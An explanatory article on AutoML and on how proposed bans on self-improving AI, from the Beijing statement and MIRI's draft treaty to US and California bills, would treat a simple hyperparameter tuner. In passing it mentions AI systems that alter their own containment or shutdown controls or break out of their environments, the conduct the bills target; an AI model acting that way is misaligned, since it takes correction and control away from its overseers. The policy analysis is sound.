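# Hyperparameter search, neural architecture search and AutoML under bans on self-improving AI

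## Automated machine learning and the idea of AI improving AI

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes choices about a machine-learning model, or about its training, that a person would otherwise make. In a simple case, a program trains a small classifier of cat and dog photographs fifty times, changing one setting, the learning rate, each time. It then keeps the classifier that does best on photographs held back from training. The software has improved a piece of AI without anyone stepping in between runs, and researchers have worked this way for decades. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups proposed to ban, pause or monitor AI that improves AI. Whether such a rule would cover the fifty-run search depends on the sense in which the search is AI improving AI, which in turn depends on how the search works.

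### Training inside, tuning outside

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. The cat-and-dog model takes in the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label. Its adjustable numbers are its weights, also called parameters, and even a small model can have tens of thousands of them. Training starts from random weights, runs labelled photographs through the model, and measures how wrong the answers are with a single number, the training loss. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With $w$ for the weights and $L_{\text{train}}$ for the training loss, the simplest form of one step is

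$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far they move. If it is too large, the weights overshoot, and if it is too small, training is slow. The formula does not change $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that affects training but that ordinary training does not change. The number of layers in the network is another hyperparameter.

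A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new photographs, because the model may have fitted quirks of the ones it trained on. Developers therefore keep some labelled photographs out of training, as a validation set, and estimate the model's performance from the loss on those.

Tuning then has a nested shape, which Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, take as the defining feature of the problem. With $\lambda$ for the hyperparameters and $\Lambda$ for the set of values that the search may try, a common way to write it is

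$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\lambda)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{train}}(w, \lambda)$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop: for given settings, find the weights that make the training loss as small as possible. The left-hand part is the outer loop: among all the settings, find those whose trained weights give the smallest validation loss. In the fifty-run search $\lambda$ is just the learning rate, and the outer loop goes round fifty times. (The formula idealizes a little. Real training stops short of the exact minimum, and the learning rate matters only because it does. It is safer to read $w^*(\lambda)$ as the weights that training actually reaches.)

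Weights and hyperparameters need separate loops, as Franceschi and colleagues show with a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. One of its hyperparameters is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model simple, and the search may set it anywhere from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$. Because the penalty can only add to the training loss, a procedure that chose the weights and penalty strength together to minimize that loss would always pick $10^{-5}$, and the penalty would no longer restrain the model. The outer loop therefore needs its own score, computed on data the inner loop has not used. That score becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a search picks the best of fifty candidates on the same validation photographs, the winner's score is partly luck, a limitation that *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026)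 also notes. An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires a third set of photographs that neither loop has used.

The other difficulty is computing time, since each turn of the outer loop is a whole training run. Franceschi and colleagues put the time for one run of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, at more than two hours on a standard collection of small pictures, using a single rented cloud machine. Fifty runs in a row would take over four days. Much of the research on tuning is about choosing the next trial well or stopping a bad one early.

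Tuning can improve results substantially, sometimes about as much as using a better model. Another program tuned the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%. The outer score in that case was the win rate; it does not have to be a validation loss. On the product reviews, careful tuning brought logistic regression, a plain statistical model, to 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two neural networks of a kind that was then the state of the art.

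### What the outer loop changes

Four families of methods share this two-level structure but differ in what the outer loop changes. Hyperparameter search changes settings such as the learning rate, and usually holds them fixed during each run. Neural architecture search (NAS) changes which operations the network contains and how they connect. Population-based training (PBT) trains many models in parallel and changes both their weights and their settings during training, overwriting weak models with altered copies of strong ones. With a learned optimizer, the outer loop changes the update rule by training a second model that computes the updates to the first model's weights.

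The borders between them are soft. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write their problem with the same formula as above, with an architecture in the place of $\lambda$, and report that some researchers treat NAS as a branch of hyperparameter search. They add that the techniques are often quite different, because a network's layout is a graph and a learning rate is a number. The learned optimizer departs further from the pattern. In Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, the hand-written step $-\alpha \nabla L$ gives way to a learned one:

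$$w_{t+1} = w_t + g\big(\nabla L(w_t), \varphi\big)$$

Here $g$ is a small neural network with weights $\varphi$. The outer loop adjusts $\varphi$ to lower the average loss over a collection of training problems. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained $g$ with Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer, and chose Adam's learning rate by random search. So a search tuned the training of a program that trained other programs. Stacks like this are routine in the field, and anyone who wants to regulate "AI that improves AI" has to decide which layer the phrase refers to.

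None of the families is new. Franceschi and colleagues trace hyperparameter search to a 1951 statistical method for planning experiments. They trace Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one, to 1975. According to White and colleagues, architecture search has existed since at least the late 1980s, though it drew little notice until a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They credit genetic algorithms for many of the ideas and cite evolutionary methods from 2006 in which models already inherited weights while their hyperparameters evolved.

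Early work on learned optimizers was closer to literal self-modification than most of what followed. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales et al., 2020) dates learning to learn to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Such networks were very hard to train, as Andrychowicz and colleagues remark of the later versions. Their own design keeps the optimizer separate from the network it trains.

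### Three things "self-improvement" can mean

In its weakest sense, self-improvement is a model getting better at its task during training. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, acknowledged this sense in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, describing "a kind of self-improvement that happens during normal machine learning". Each of the fifty runs is an instance, as is the training of every other neural network, so a ban that used the word this way would ban machine learning.

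The word can also cover one program improving another. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimizes a different one. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. The fifty-run search is an example, because the classifier changes from run to run while the search program's code stays the same. Yampolskiy puts evolutionary algorithms and learning to learn in the same class, and expects diminishing returns from all of these methods once the easy gains are gone.

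Recursive self-improvement is the strong sense of AI improving AI, and most of the worry is about it. A system improves its own ability to improve, or in Yampolskiy's phrase "gets better at getting better". The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the mid-1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Running a program on its own code is not enough to produce this. Yampolskiy imagines a tool that speeds up source code and is run on its own source. It might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing a few rounds later.

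Kumar distinguishes ordinary learning from a system that redesigns itself. On this view, a model in training cannot fundamentally change its design, and the systems of 2019 needed a person to give them new code and a new training algorithm before they could advance dramatically. This is plainly right for the cat-and-dog classifier, since no amount of training will give it an extra layer. AutoML makes the distinction harder to maintain, because architecture search produces a new design and a learned optimizer is a new training algorithm, and a person wrote neither. Most of these methods still fall short of self-redesign because the classifier does not redesign itself, and the search program that redesigns it does not change its own code. In the second part of the interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar describes self-improvement as a "parent"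 agent modifying itself into a "child". A random search over learning rates has no parent in this sense, because each run is independent of the runs before it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Singularity*, makes the same point more sharply. Evolution built ever more complicated animals while natural selection itself, which Yudkowsky calls a "protected interpreter", stayed almost unchanged. Science likewise builds on science while the human brain stays the same. Yudkowsky feared a system that could rewrite the part that does the optimizing. Some level always stays fixed, if only the machine code or the laws of physics, so what matters is whether the optimizing happens at that level. In the fifty-run search it does, because the update rule, the list of learning rates and the final comparison all stay fixed, and only what they produce changes. A learned optimizer removes one piece,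 the update rule, from the fixed level.

### Where current definitions put AutoML

Recent definitions of recursive self-improvement do not agree on how to classify AutoML. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require that a system modify itself, keep the change, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further changes to itself. The fifty-run search does not meet the first requirement because it does not modify itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish "bounded" refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended improvement, which also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and has no fixed anchor. By that test the fifty-run search is bounded, because the validation photographs never change. A learned optimizer is harder to classify, because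 it changes the machinery of improvement but keeps a fixed anchor.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive improvement much more broadly. Even its narrowest version includes AI systems that produce better architectures, optimizers and search algorithms for the next generation, and it treats the "self" as purely structural, so no single program has to rewrite itself. On that reading, architecture search and learned optimizers produce some of the listed improvements, whatever one calls the programs doing the search. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to such broad use of the term. Lermen considers tuning parameters and curating data to raise a benchmark score to be automated research of the sort people already do, which falls outside recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense. Lermen still expects such automation to speed up AI development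 substantially, so a narrow definition does not by itself show that the practices it excludes are harmless.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether the improved model is used in the process that improved it. A better cat-and-dog classifier doesn't help run the next search, but a better language model may if its job includes writing the next search program. The tuning code could be the same in both cases, so a regulator who inspected only that code might not be able to tell them apart.

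Kumar had already considered allowing only limited kinds of self-improvement, such as software updates and extra memory, but was doubtful. Kumar argued that ruling out even one specific kind of modification would require an understanding of self-improvement so deep that it would probably solve the whole safety problem. Kumar had far more capable agents in mind than a learning-rate search, and lawmakers do not need a proof, but they too must separate the kinds of self-improvement to allow from the kinds to ban. Read literally, a ban on AI that improves AI could outlaw the fifty-run search along with the self-improvement it is meant to prevent. Exempting the search requires a justification, and the usual ones are that people defined a narrow space for it, that people set its objective from outside, and that such searches have been used for decades without incident.

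## What proposed bans on self-improving AI say

Suppose an engineer writes a tuner, a short program that runs a learning-rate search like the fifty-run one, and leaves it running overnight. The model being tuned could be the cat-and-dog classifier or a large language model at a leading AI company. For several of the proposals, that difference matters more than what the tuner does.

The proposals include two statements of principle, a draft treaty, several American bills and a chief executive's outline for a law. None was in force in early December 2026.

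### Two statements of principle

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a non-binding statement in Beijing in March 2024 with a short list of red lines for AI. One of them rules out any AI system that can copy itself or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. The same red line extends to an AI system that builds new ones with abilities similar to its own or greater.

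The main clause doesn't cover the tuner, because the word "itself" limits it to systems that improve themselves, and the tuner improves a classifier without changing its own code. The extension to new systems could cover it, because a random search over learning rates has almost no abilities of its own, so nearly any model it produces has greater ones. If the tuner counts as an AI system at all, whether the extension bans it then depends on human approval and assistance. The engineer approved the search by starting it, and assisted by choosing the rates and supplying the photographs, but nobody approves or assists between runs. A rule that required fresh approval for every improvement would stop the tuner after its first run. It seems more natural to let one approval cover a search whose steps the engineer set in advance, and on that reading the tuner is allowed.

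*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a rule of "no AIs improving AIs". The rule leaves out the word "itself", so the AI doing the improving and the AI being improved can be separate systems, as the tuner and the classifier are. It applies where an AI plays a major role in the improvement, and the plan gives examples of help too trivial to count. It is unclear whether a tuner's role is major. The role can be large if measured by results, as it was for AlphaGo, but it is tiny if measured by how much of the design the tuner decides, since the engineer chose everything except one number.

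A simple tuner probably falls outside the rule because of what the plan counts as an AI. *A Narrow Path* uses the term "found systems" for AIs that come from mathematical optimization and that people did not write. The classifier is a found system, but a person wrote the random search line by line, so no found system is doing the improving. A learned optimizer is a found system, so it would fall under the rule. People disagree about programs in between, such as a tuner that fits a statistical model to its past trials. The plan is a policy proposal and leaves the statutory wording to governments.

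### Compute limits in the MIRI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has no article on AI improving AI. Instead, it has separate limits on training computation and on research. MIRI describes the draft as an illustration by people who are not policymakers, and calls its numbers guesses.

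Article IV limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use, each roughly one multiplication or addition. It bans any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, with a lower ceiling of $10^{23}$ for further training of an existing model. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ must be reported in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and runs below $10^{22}$ face no requirements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 400 times the reporting threshold.

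Even if each of the fifty runs in the cat-and-dog search took two hours on an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2025, at the full speed of 990 trillion operations a second that the draft assigns to it, the whole search would use about $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is less than a twenty-fifth of the reporting line, so Article IV places no requirements on the engineer, however the compute is counted.

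The counting matters a great deal for a larger search because of how the draft defines a training run. The term covers any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, by gradients or by other search or learning methods, and the draft's examples include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Few of the other proposals come as close to mentioning hyperparameter tuning explicitly.

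### One search or five hundred training runs

Take a search of 500 trials at $10^{20}$ FLOP each. Every trial on its own is a hundred times below the reporting line. Added together, they come to

$$500 \times 10^{20} = 5 \times 10^{22} \ \text{FLOP}$$

which is five times above it. If the trials count separately, the engineer owes the agency nothing. If they count as one run, the engineer must file a report with all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and must give inspectors supervised access to the data. Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, though it can extend the period as often as it likes.

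The list of examples supports adding the trials up. It includes the search itself as a kind of training run, which would be largely unnecessary if only the individual trials counted, because each trial is already a training run under the general definition. The qualifier "that update parameters" plausibly excludes searches that tune the settings of a finished model, such as how much randomness it uses in picking its next word, because those searches don't change the weights. The draft excludes prompting from its list of methods for the same reason. The qualifier could also be read more narrowly, as covering only methods such as population-based training, where weights pass from one stage of the search to the next. On the broader reading, an ordinary learning-rate search is covered, since every trial in it trains a model.

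Other parts of the draft suggest that each training run produces one model. The definition refers to "an AI's parameters", in the singular, and 500 trials that each start from fresh random weights produce 500 AIs. Article IV lets the agency ask for checkpoints of "the model", including the final one. The drafters included a rule against splitting in Article V, which forbids governments to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring, but Article IV has no such rule for training runs.

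The purpose of the limits also leaves it unclear whether to add up the computation used in separate trials. The limits use computation as a proxy for capability, and the best of 500 small models is still a small model, only better tuned than the others. That is a reason to count the trials separately. But if each trial inherits weights from the one before, the 500 trials are really one long training run, and a rule that counted them separately would be useless. A sensible agency would probably add up the trials in searches that carry weights forward and be less strict about other searches. The current wording does not make that distinction, and I would not advise relying on it, since the definition slightly favors adding up the trials in both cases.

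An engineer who guesses wrong could face serious consequences, because Article II treats unauthorized development that violates the limits in Article IV as an attempt to build superintelligence. Engineers could also easily cross the reporting threshold by accident. They often let a search run until the results stop improving, so they may not know the total compute in advance, but the report is due before the first trial. At $10^{20}$ FLOP per trial, the total reaches the threshold at trial 100. Others might not notice the violation, because the draft allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could finish all 500 trials in about 37 days.

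Under one clause of Article IV, the agency approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. A tuner's list of learning rates is such a set, so if a search does need a report, the engineer could file the list with it.

### Research that the treaty restricts

Article VIII has no compute threshold. It restricts any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise the capabilities of models or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI. The definition is broad and open-ended, and includes architectures, optimizers, data curation and training algorithms. A research division of the agency would classify restricted work as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or banned, which they must prevent. The prohibition also covers funding, teaching and publishing banned research.

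The list names architectures, which neural architecture search produces, and optimizers, which meta-training produces. It does not name learning rates, though "other training methods" could include them. For hyperparameter tuning, the dividing line is probably between using a method and improving one. An engineer who finds that a learning rate of 0.003 suits a set of cat photographs has improved a classifier. If the engineer uses the same program to find a rule for setting learning rates that makes large language models cheaper to train, that improves a method and is restricted research, even if the experiments were small. Finding the rule with pencil and paper would also be restricted, because Article VIII applies whether a person or a program does the work.

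The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, sets out an agreement with the same two compute thresholds, which it calls the Strict Threshold and the Monitored Threshold. Its summary is slightly stricter about runs between the two, which need approval as well as monitoring. It describes the limit as one on "total training FLOP", which could mean the total for one model or for a whole search, so it does not resolve the case of the 500 trials. More usefully, the paper explains that the research restrictions are meant to prevent better algorithms from letting models keep improving under a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions "narrowly targeted" at research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement, and tuning a photo classifier does neither. Read with that purpose in mind, Article VIII is narrower than its wording, which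 would cover any gain in the efficiency of using AI.

The web draft would create an executive council with fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, while the paper's agreement would start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Two bills in Congress

The most direct ban proposed at the federal level is the Human Control Over AI Act from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, it would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The prohibition would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. This account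 is based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC in late September 2026, when the bill was still a plan, so the exact definitions remain open.

The tuner appears to be allowed under the summary's wording. The ban covers models, and a random search is not a model in the ordinary sense. The improvement is also not recursive, because a better classifier does not improve the tuner. A definition as broad as the one in *From AGI to ASI* would make this conclusion less certain. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license both training and deployment. A tuner at one of those companies would therefore be part of a licensed training run even if the ban did not cover it.

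The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set conditions on the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models before release. It contains no ban. NIST's director could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much "an artificial intelligence system" had helped to "facilitate or conduct" research on the model or its development. The developer might have to provide its own metrics, or an estimate of how much of that work went ahead without human review. The testing would also have to measure how well the new model can do AI research on its own.

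Whether a developer must disclose a tuner here depends partly on the word "facilitate." A tuner facilitated a frontier model's development if it picked the model's learning rate, as it might in an overnight run with nobody reviewing the individual trials. If the tuner also counts as an artificial intelligence system, the developer has to disclose it. The engineer with the cat photographs has nothing to disclose, because the duty applies only to frontier developers that sign a testing agreement.

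Including hyperparameter tuners would do companies little harm, but it could make the reported figures less useful. Labs have run automated searches for years, so a figure for unreviewed AI work that counted every trial would have been high long before language models could do research, and the rise that the sponsors want to detect would be harder to see. The sponsors' description of the bill is narrower than its disclosure clause. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the office of George Whitesides, a California Democrat, describes the aim as tracking how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". But Whitesides also warns in it of what happens when people "let machines train machines", a phrase that fits a learning-rate search too. He introduced the bill with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, in response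 to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

### California and the Amodei plan

California state senator Josh Becker went further with Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. He introduced it on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, with the backing of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The bill would apply only to the five fastest-moving labs, which Becker did not name. Those labs would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would also cap some of that computing power and require a waiting period before a lab could use a new model internally to train others.

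Whether the tuner's computing counts toward the cap depends on what the cap measures, which early accounts of the bill describe differently. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable successors. A classifier is not a tuner's successor, so the search would not count. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes a limit on the resources for developing a system's ability to improve itself recursively, which would not cover the search either. But *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, describes "proportional compute limits on AI R&D". Under that kind of limit, every tuning trial would count, because tuning is research and development whether or not an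 AI does it.

California's Office of Emergency Services would have considerable power over the details. According to the San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could separately limit frontier research and the use of AI to automate AI research, once there is a finding that progress is dangerously fast. A hyperparameter tuner would fall under the limits on research, but would fall under the limits on automation only if it is an AI. The office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, so the rules for a given search could change during the year.

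Mowshowitz endorses the bill as a real brake on progress but expects serious objections to its main provisions. One commentator cited there is already uneasy about capping a fraction of a lab's computing power. Hyperparameter tuning gives one reason for unease, because a lab could get under a cap on self-improvement by relabeling other work as ordinary tuning, while a cap on all research would hold back ordinary tuning too. In The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), Becker worries about an "explosive growth in capabilities" beyond human control, which fifty runs with different learning rates are unlikely to cause.

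State senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on the development of recursive self-improvement technology. This appears to be Senate Bill 11, which Mowshowitz calls "an outright moratorium". KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) more loosely describes the target as "self-improving artificial intelligence". That phrase could cover any model that gets better during training, so whether the bill covers hyperparameter tuning depends almost entirely on how it defines self-improvement. McNerney's companion measure would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators.

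Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 is milder. It would put evaluators inside frontier labs and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk that the labs must report on. Its model-size threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's reporting threshold and ten times the level at which the treaty bans training. All these California bills are at the start of the legislative process, and the session's main work begins on January 4, 2027.

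*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines a federal law for legislators to take up. The law would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. It would also set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

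The waiting period, like Becker's, depends on which system does the work. Random search doesn't get stronger from year to year, so it never triggers the wait, however much it improves the model it tunes. If a lab had its newest language model choose the learning rates instead, the wait could apply, even if the model chose the same rates that random search would have tried.

The table gives the result for each text, on the wording and descriptions available in early December 2026.

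| Text | Who or what it covers | Ban or monitoring | Does it reach the tuner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (2024) | AI systems that copy or improve themselves, or create systems of similar or greater ability | Ban without human approval and assistance | No, if starting the search counts as approval |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | AIs with a major role in improving AIs | Ban | Probably not, if people wrote the tuner |
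| MIRI draft treaty, Article IV | Training runs, by amount of computation | Reporting from $10^{22}$ FLOP, ban above $10^{24}$ | Not the photo search; the 500-trial search if its trials add up |
| MIRI draft treaty, Article VIII | Research that improves AI methods | Monitoring or ban, by class of research | Only if the search yields a better general method |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | Ban until an agency approves | Probably not |
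| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Frontier developers with a federal testing agreement | Monitoring | At a frontier lab, if the tuner counts as an AI system |
| California SB 27 (Becker) | The five fastest-moving labs | Monitoring, a compute cap and a waiting period | At those labs, if the cap covers all research |
| California pause bill (McNerney) | Recursive self-improvement technology | Temporary ban | Depends on the definition |
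| California AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan) | Frontier developers | Monitoring | No ban; a simple tuner is an unlikely subject for a risk report |
| Amodei plan | Frontier labs and their much stronger new models | Testing, a waiting period and power to block training | No, unless a new model does the tuning |

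## Four views of automated machine learning under a ban

People who agree on most of the technical facts disagree about whether a ban should cover the overnight tuner, which is a separate question from whether its wording does. Some hold that no workable rule can tell a tuner from a researcher, while others think a ban with the right scope would leave ordinary tuning alone. A third group sees AI improving AI as engineering that people direct. A fourth sees AutoML as an early part of a path to general AI, which regulators should not allow without scrutiny. Several of these writers never discussed a ban, so applying their arguments to one takes some extrapolation.

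### The line between a tuner and a researcher

Cody Rushing, an AI safety researcher, responded to ControlAI's plan in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024). Rushing finds most of the plan's safety conditions reasonable, including the one against AIs that can break out of their environments, but calls "no AIs improving AIs" extreme. The plan allows help it considers minor, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, writing trivial functions or correcting typos. Rushing expects any boundary between major and minor roles to be "far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful".

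The main example is a hyperparameter search. Engineers often run these searches through wandb, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, and many have a coding assistant draft the search function, then edit the draft. Rushing considers that function trivial. It is surely easy to write, but it may run hundreds of trials, and tuning sometimes improves a model as much as a better design would. If regulators judge the assistant's role by the code's effect, they ban everyday programming help, but if they judge it by the code's difficulty, an assistant could write an entire research pipeline one easy function at a time. The engineer could also have written the function unaided, only more slowly, and nobody has said how much time an assistant must save before its role is major.

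Rushing also doubts that the condition is worth its cost. It is meant to prevent an accidental explosion in capabilities, which Rushing calls a controversial threat, and to stop malicious actors from using AI to build dangerous models faster, which Rushing thinks other measures would do better. Leading labs, meanwhile, would fight a rule that obstructs their main work. Rushing would prefer a cheaper plan built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer could contain a model that was trying to cause harm. (Rushing describes the whole position as "semi-weakly held".)

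A rule can work even if its boundary is vague. Statutes often use words like "substantial" and "reasonable", and a typo corrector is easy to distinguish from a language model that plans, runs and interprets its own training experiments. The objection is stronger because the boundary keeps moving. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff used early chatbots for short code snippets, and that by 2025–2026 coding agents were writing and editing code themselves, sometimes whole files. A search function drafted by an assistant was a borderline case in 2024, but a regulator applying the same standard now would find AI playing a major role throughout a lab's ordinary programming.

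### Sparing tuners by scope

In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's team answered the objection by saying that the rule covers only found systems and so applies to just "a very small subset of all AI activities". The reply was that gradient descent found the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, so the rule is "still fairly onerous".

Both sides seem right, because they are counting different things. Found systems are a small share of the world's software but almost all of the AI that anyone would want help from. The definition exempts a hand-written random search, as ControlAI wants, but it gives a stranger result in Rushing's example. No found system is involved if the engineer types the search function, but one is if Copilot produces the same lines, and then the argument over major roles starts again. ControlAI could reasonably accept that result.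 It is worried about a loop in which found systems help to make better found systems, and a better Copilot may write better search functions, while random search stays the same.

Scher and colleagues limit their ban in a different way, by asking what the research improves. Their reason for restricting research is that better algorithms erode a cap on computation, and they estimate from past trends how fast this happens: the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If a model takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take

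$$C(n) = \frac{10^{24}}{3^{n}} \ \text{FLOP}$$

after $n$ years. This falls to $10^{22}$, the level at which their agreement starts monitoring, in a little over four years. After about seven, a single run could match today's $10^{24}$ model on the computing budget of the entire fifty-run photo search. Regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and would eventually be monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible.

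Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning will turn out to need far less computation.

An architecture search that discovered a successor to the transformer would weaken a compute cap as much as a human discovery would, but finding a good learning rate for a cat-photo classifier would not weaken it. Scher and colleagues therefore want explicit exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. For the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, possibly from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. Hyperparameter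 search fits these rules fairly well, since an approved optimizer would presumably remain approved at a different learning rate.

AutoML seems to make a ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the small number of people able to do the restricted research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and keep track of. AutoML reduces the need for such people, so governments would learn less from watching them as software does more of the research.

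### Engineering that people direct

K. Eric Drexler sees no sharp break between today's tools and AI that improves AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that progress in AI comes from research and development, a collection of loosely connected tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for architectures, none of which requires a general mind. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one at a time. His examples of tasks that software had already taken over by 2017 are hyperparameter search, the discovery of better gradient-descent rules, and architecture search.

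The process is recursive, because better AI technology produces better tools for making AI technology, but no system in it has to modify itself. A tuner produces a classifier, which can then run as fixed software that cannot improve anything. Drexler therefore thinks that AI development could produce self-transforming agents, and that they might be dangerous, but that they have no natural role in carrying out the development.

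People keep control by deciding what to build, defining the search spaces, and testing the results before release. Drexler separates research on basic components, which could run fast and recursively without trouble, from applications that act in the world and need careful management. People can guide the research from outside the fast loop. On this account, requiring an engineer to approve each of the fifty learning rates would slow the work without making it safer, and a regulator should look at what happens to the finished classifier.

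According to Drexler, even narrow automated searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, and with enough of the work automated, AI could advance at a pace that, "while readily controlled, has no obvious limits". Drexler also expects that the same development services could help someone build dangerous agents. Drexler's later post *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the process as already under way. One example is automatic differentiation, software that works out gradients, which researchers used to derive by hand for each family of models. It took over a large part of AI research, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to ban it. Another example is tuning, where methods that choose their trials well, or test candidates on short runs first, often need a tenth as much computation as trying every combination on a grid.

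François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, is more doubtful that such a loop could speed up at all. In a 2017 essay, he attacks the idea of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at general problem-solving that designs better AIs and sets off a self-improvement loop, as quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In passages quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet replies that self-improving systems already exist, including human civilization. He argues that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions hold them to linear progress, or to an S-shaped curve that levels off. On this view, a lab with a better tuner would soon be limited by something else, such as data or chips.

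Crivello objects that civilization's progress has already been exponential. Drexler's criticism matters more for AutoML. He cites Chollet's essay as an example of the complacency that comes from assuming an intelligence explosion requires a self-improving agent. If tuners and architecture searches are already part of the loop, an argument against seed AI does not show that the loop will stay slow.

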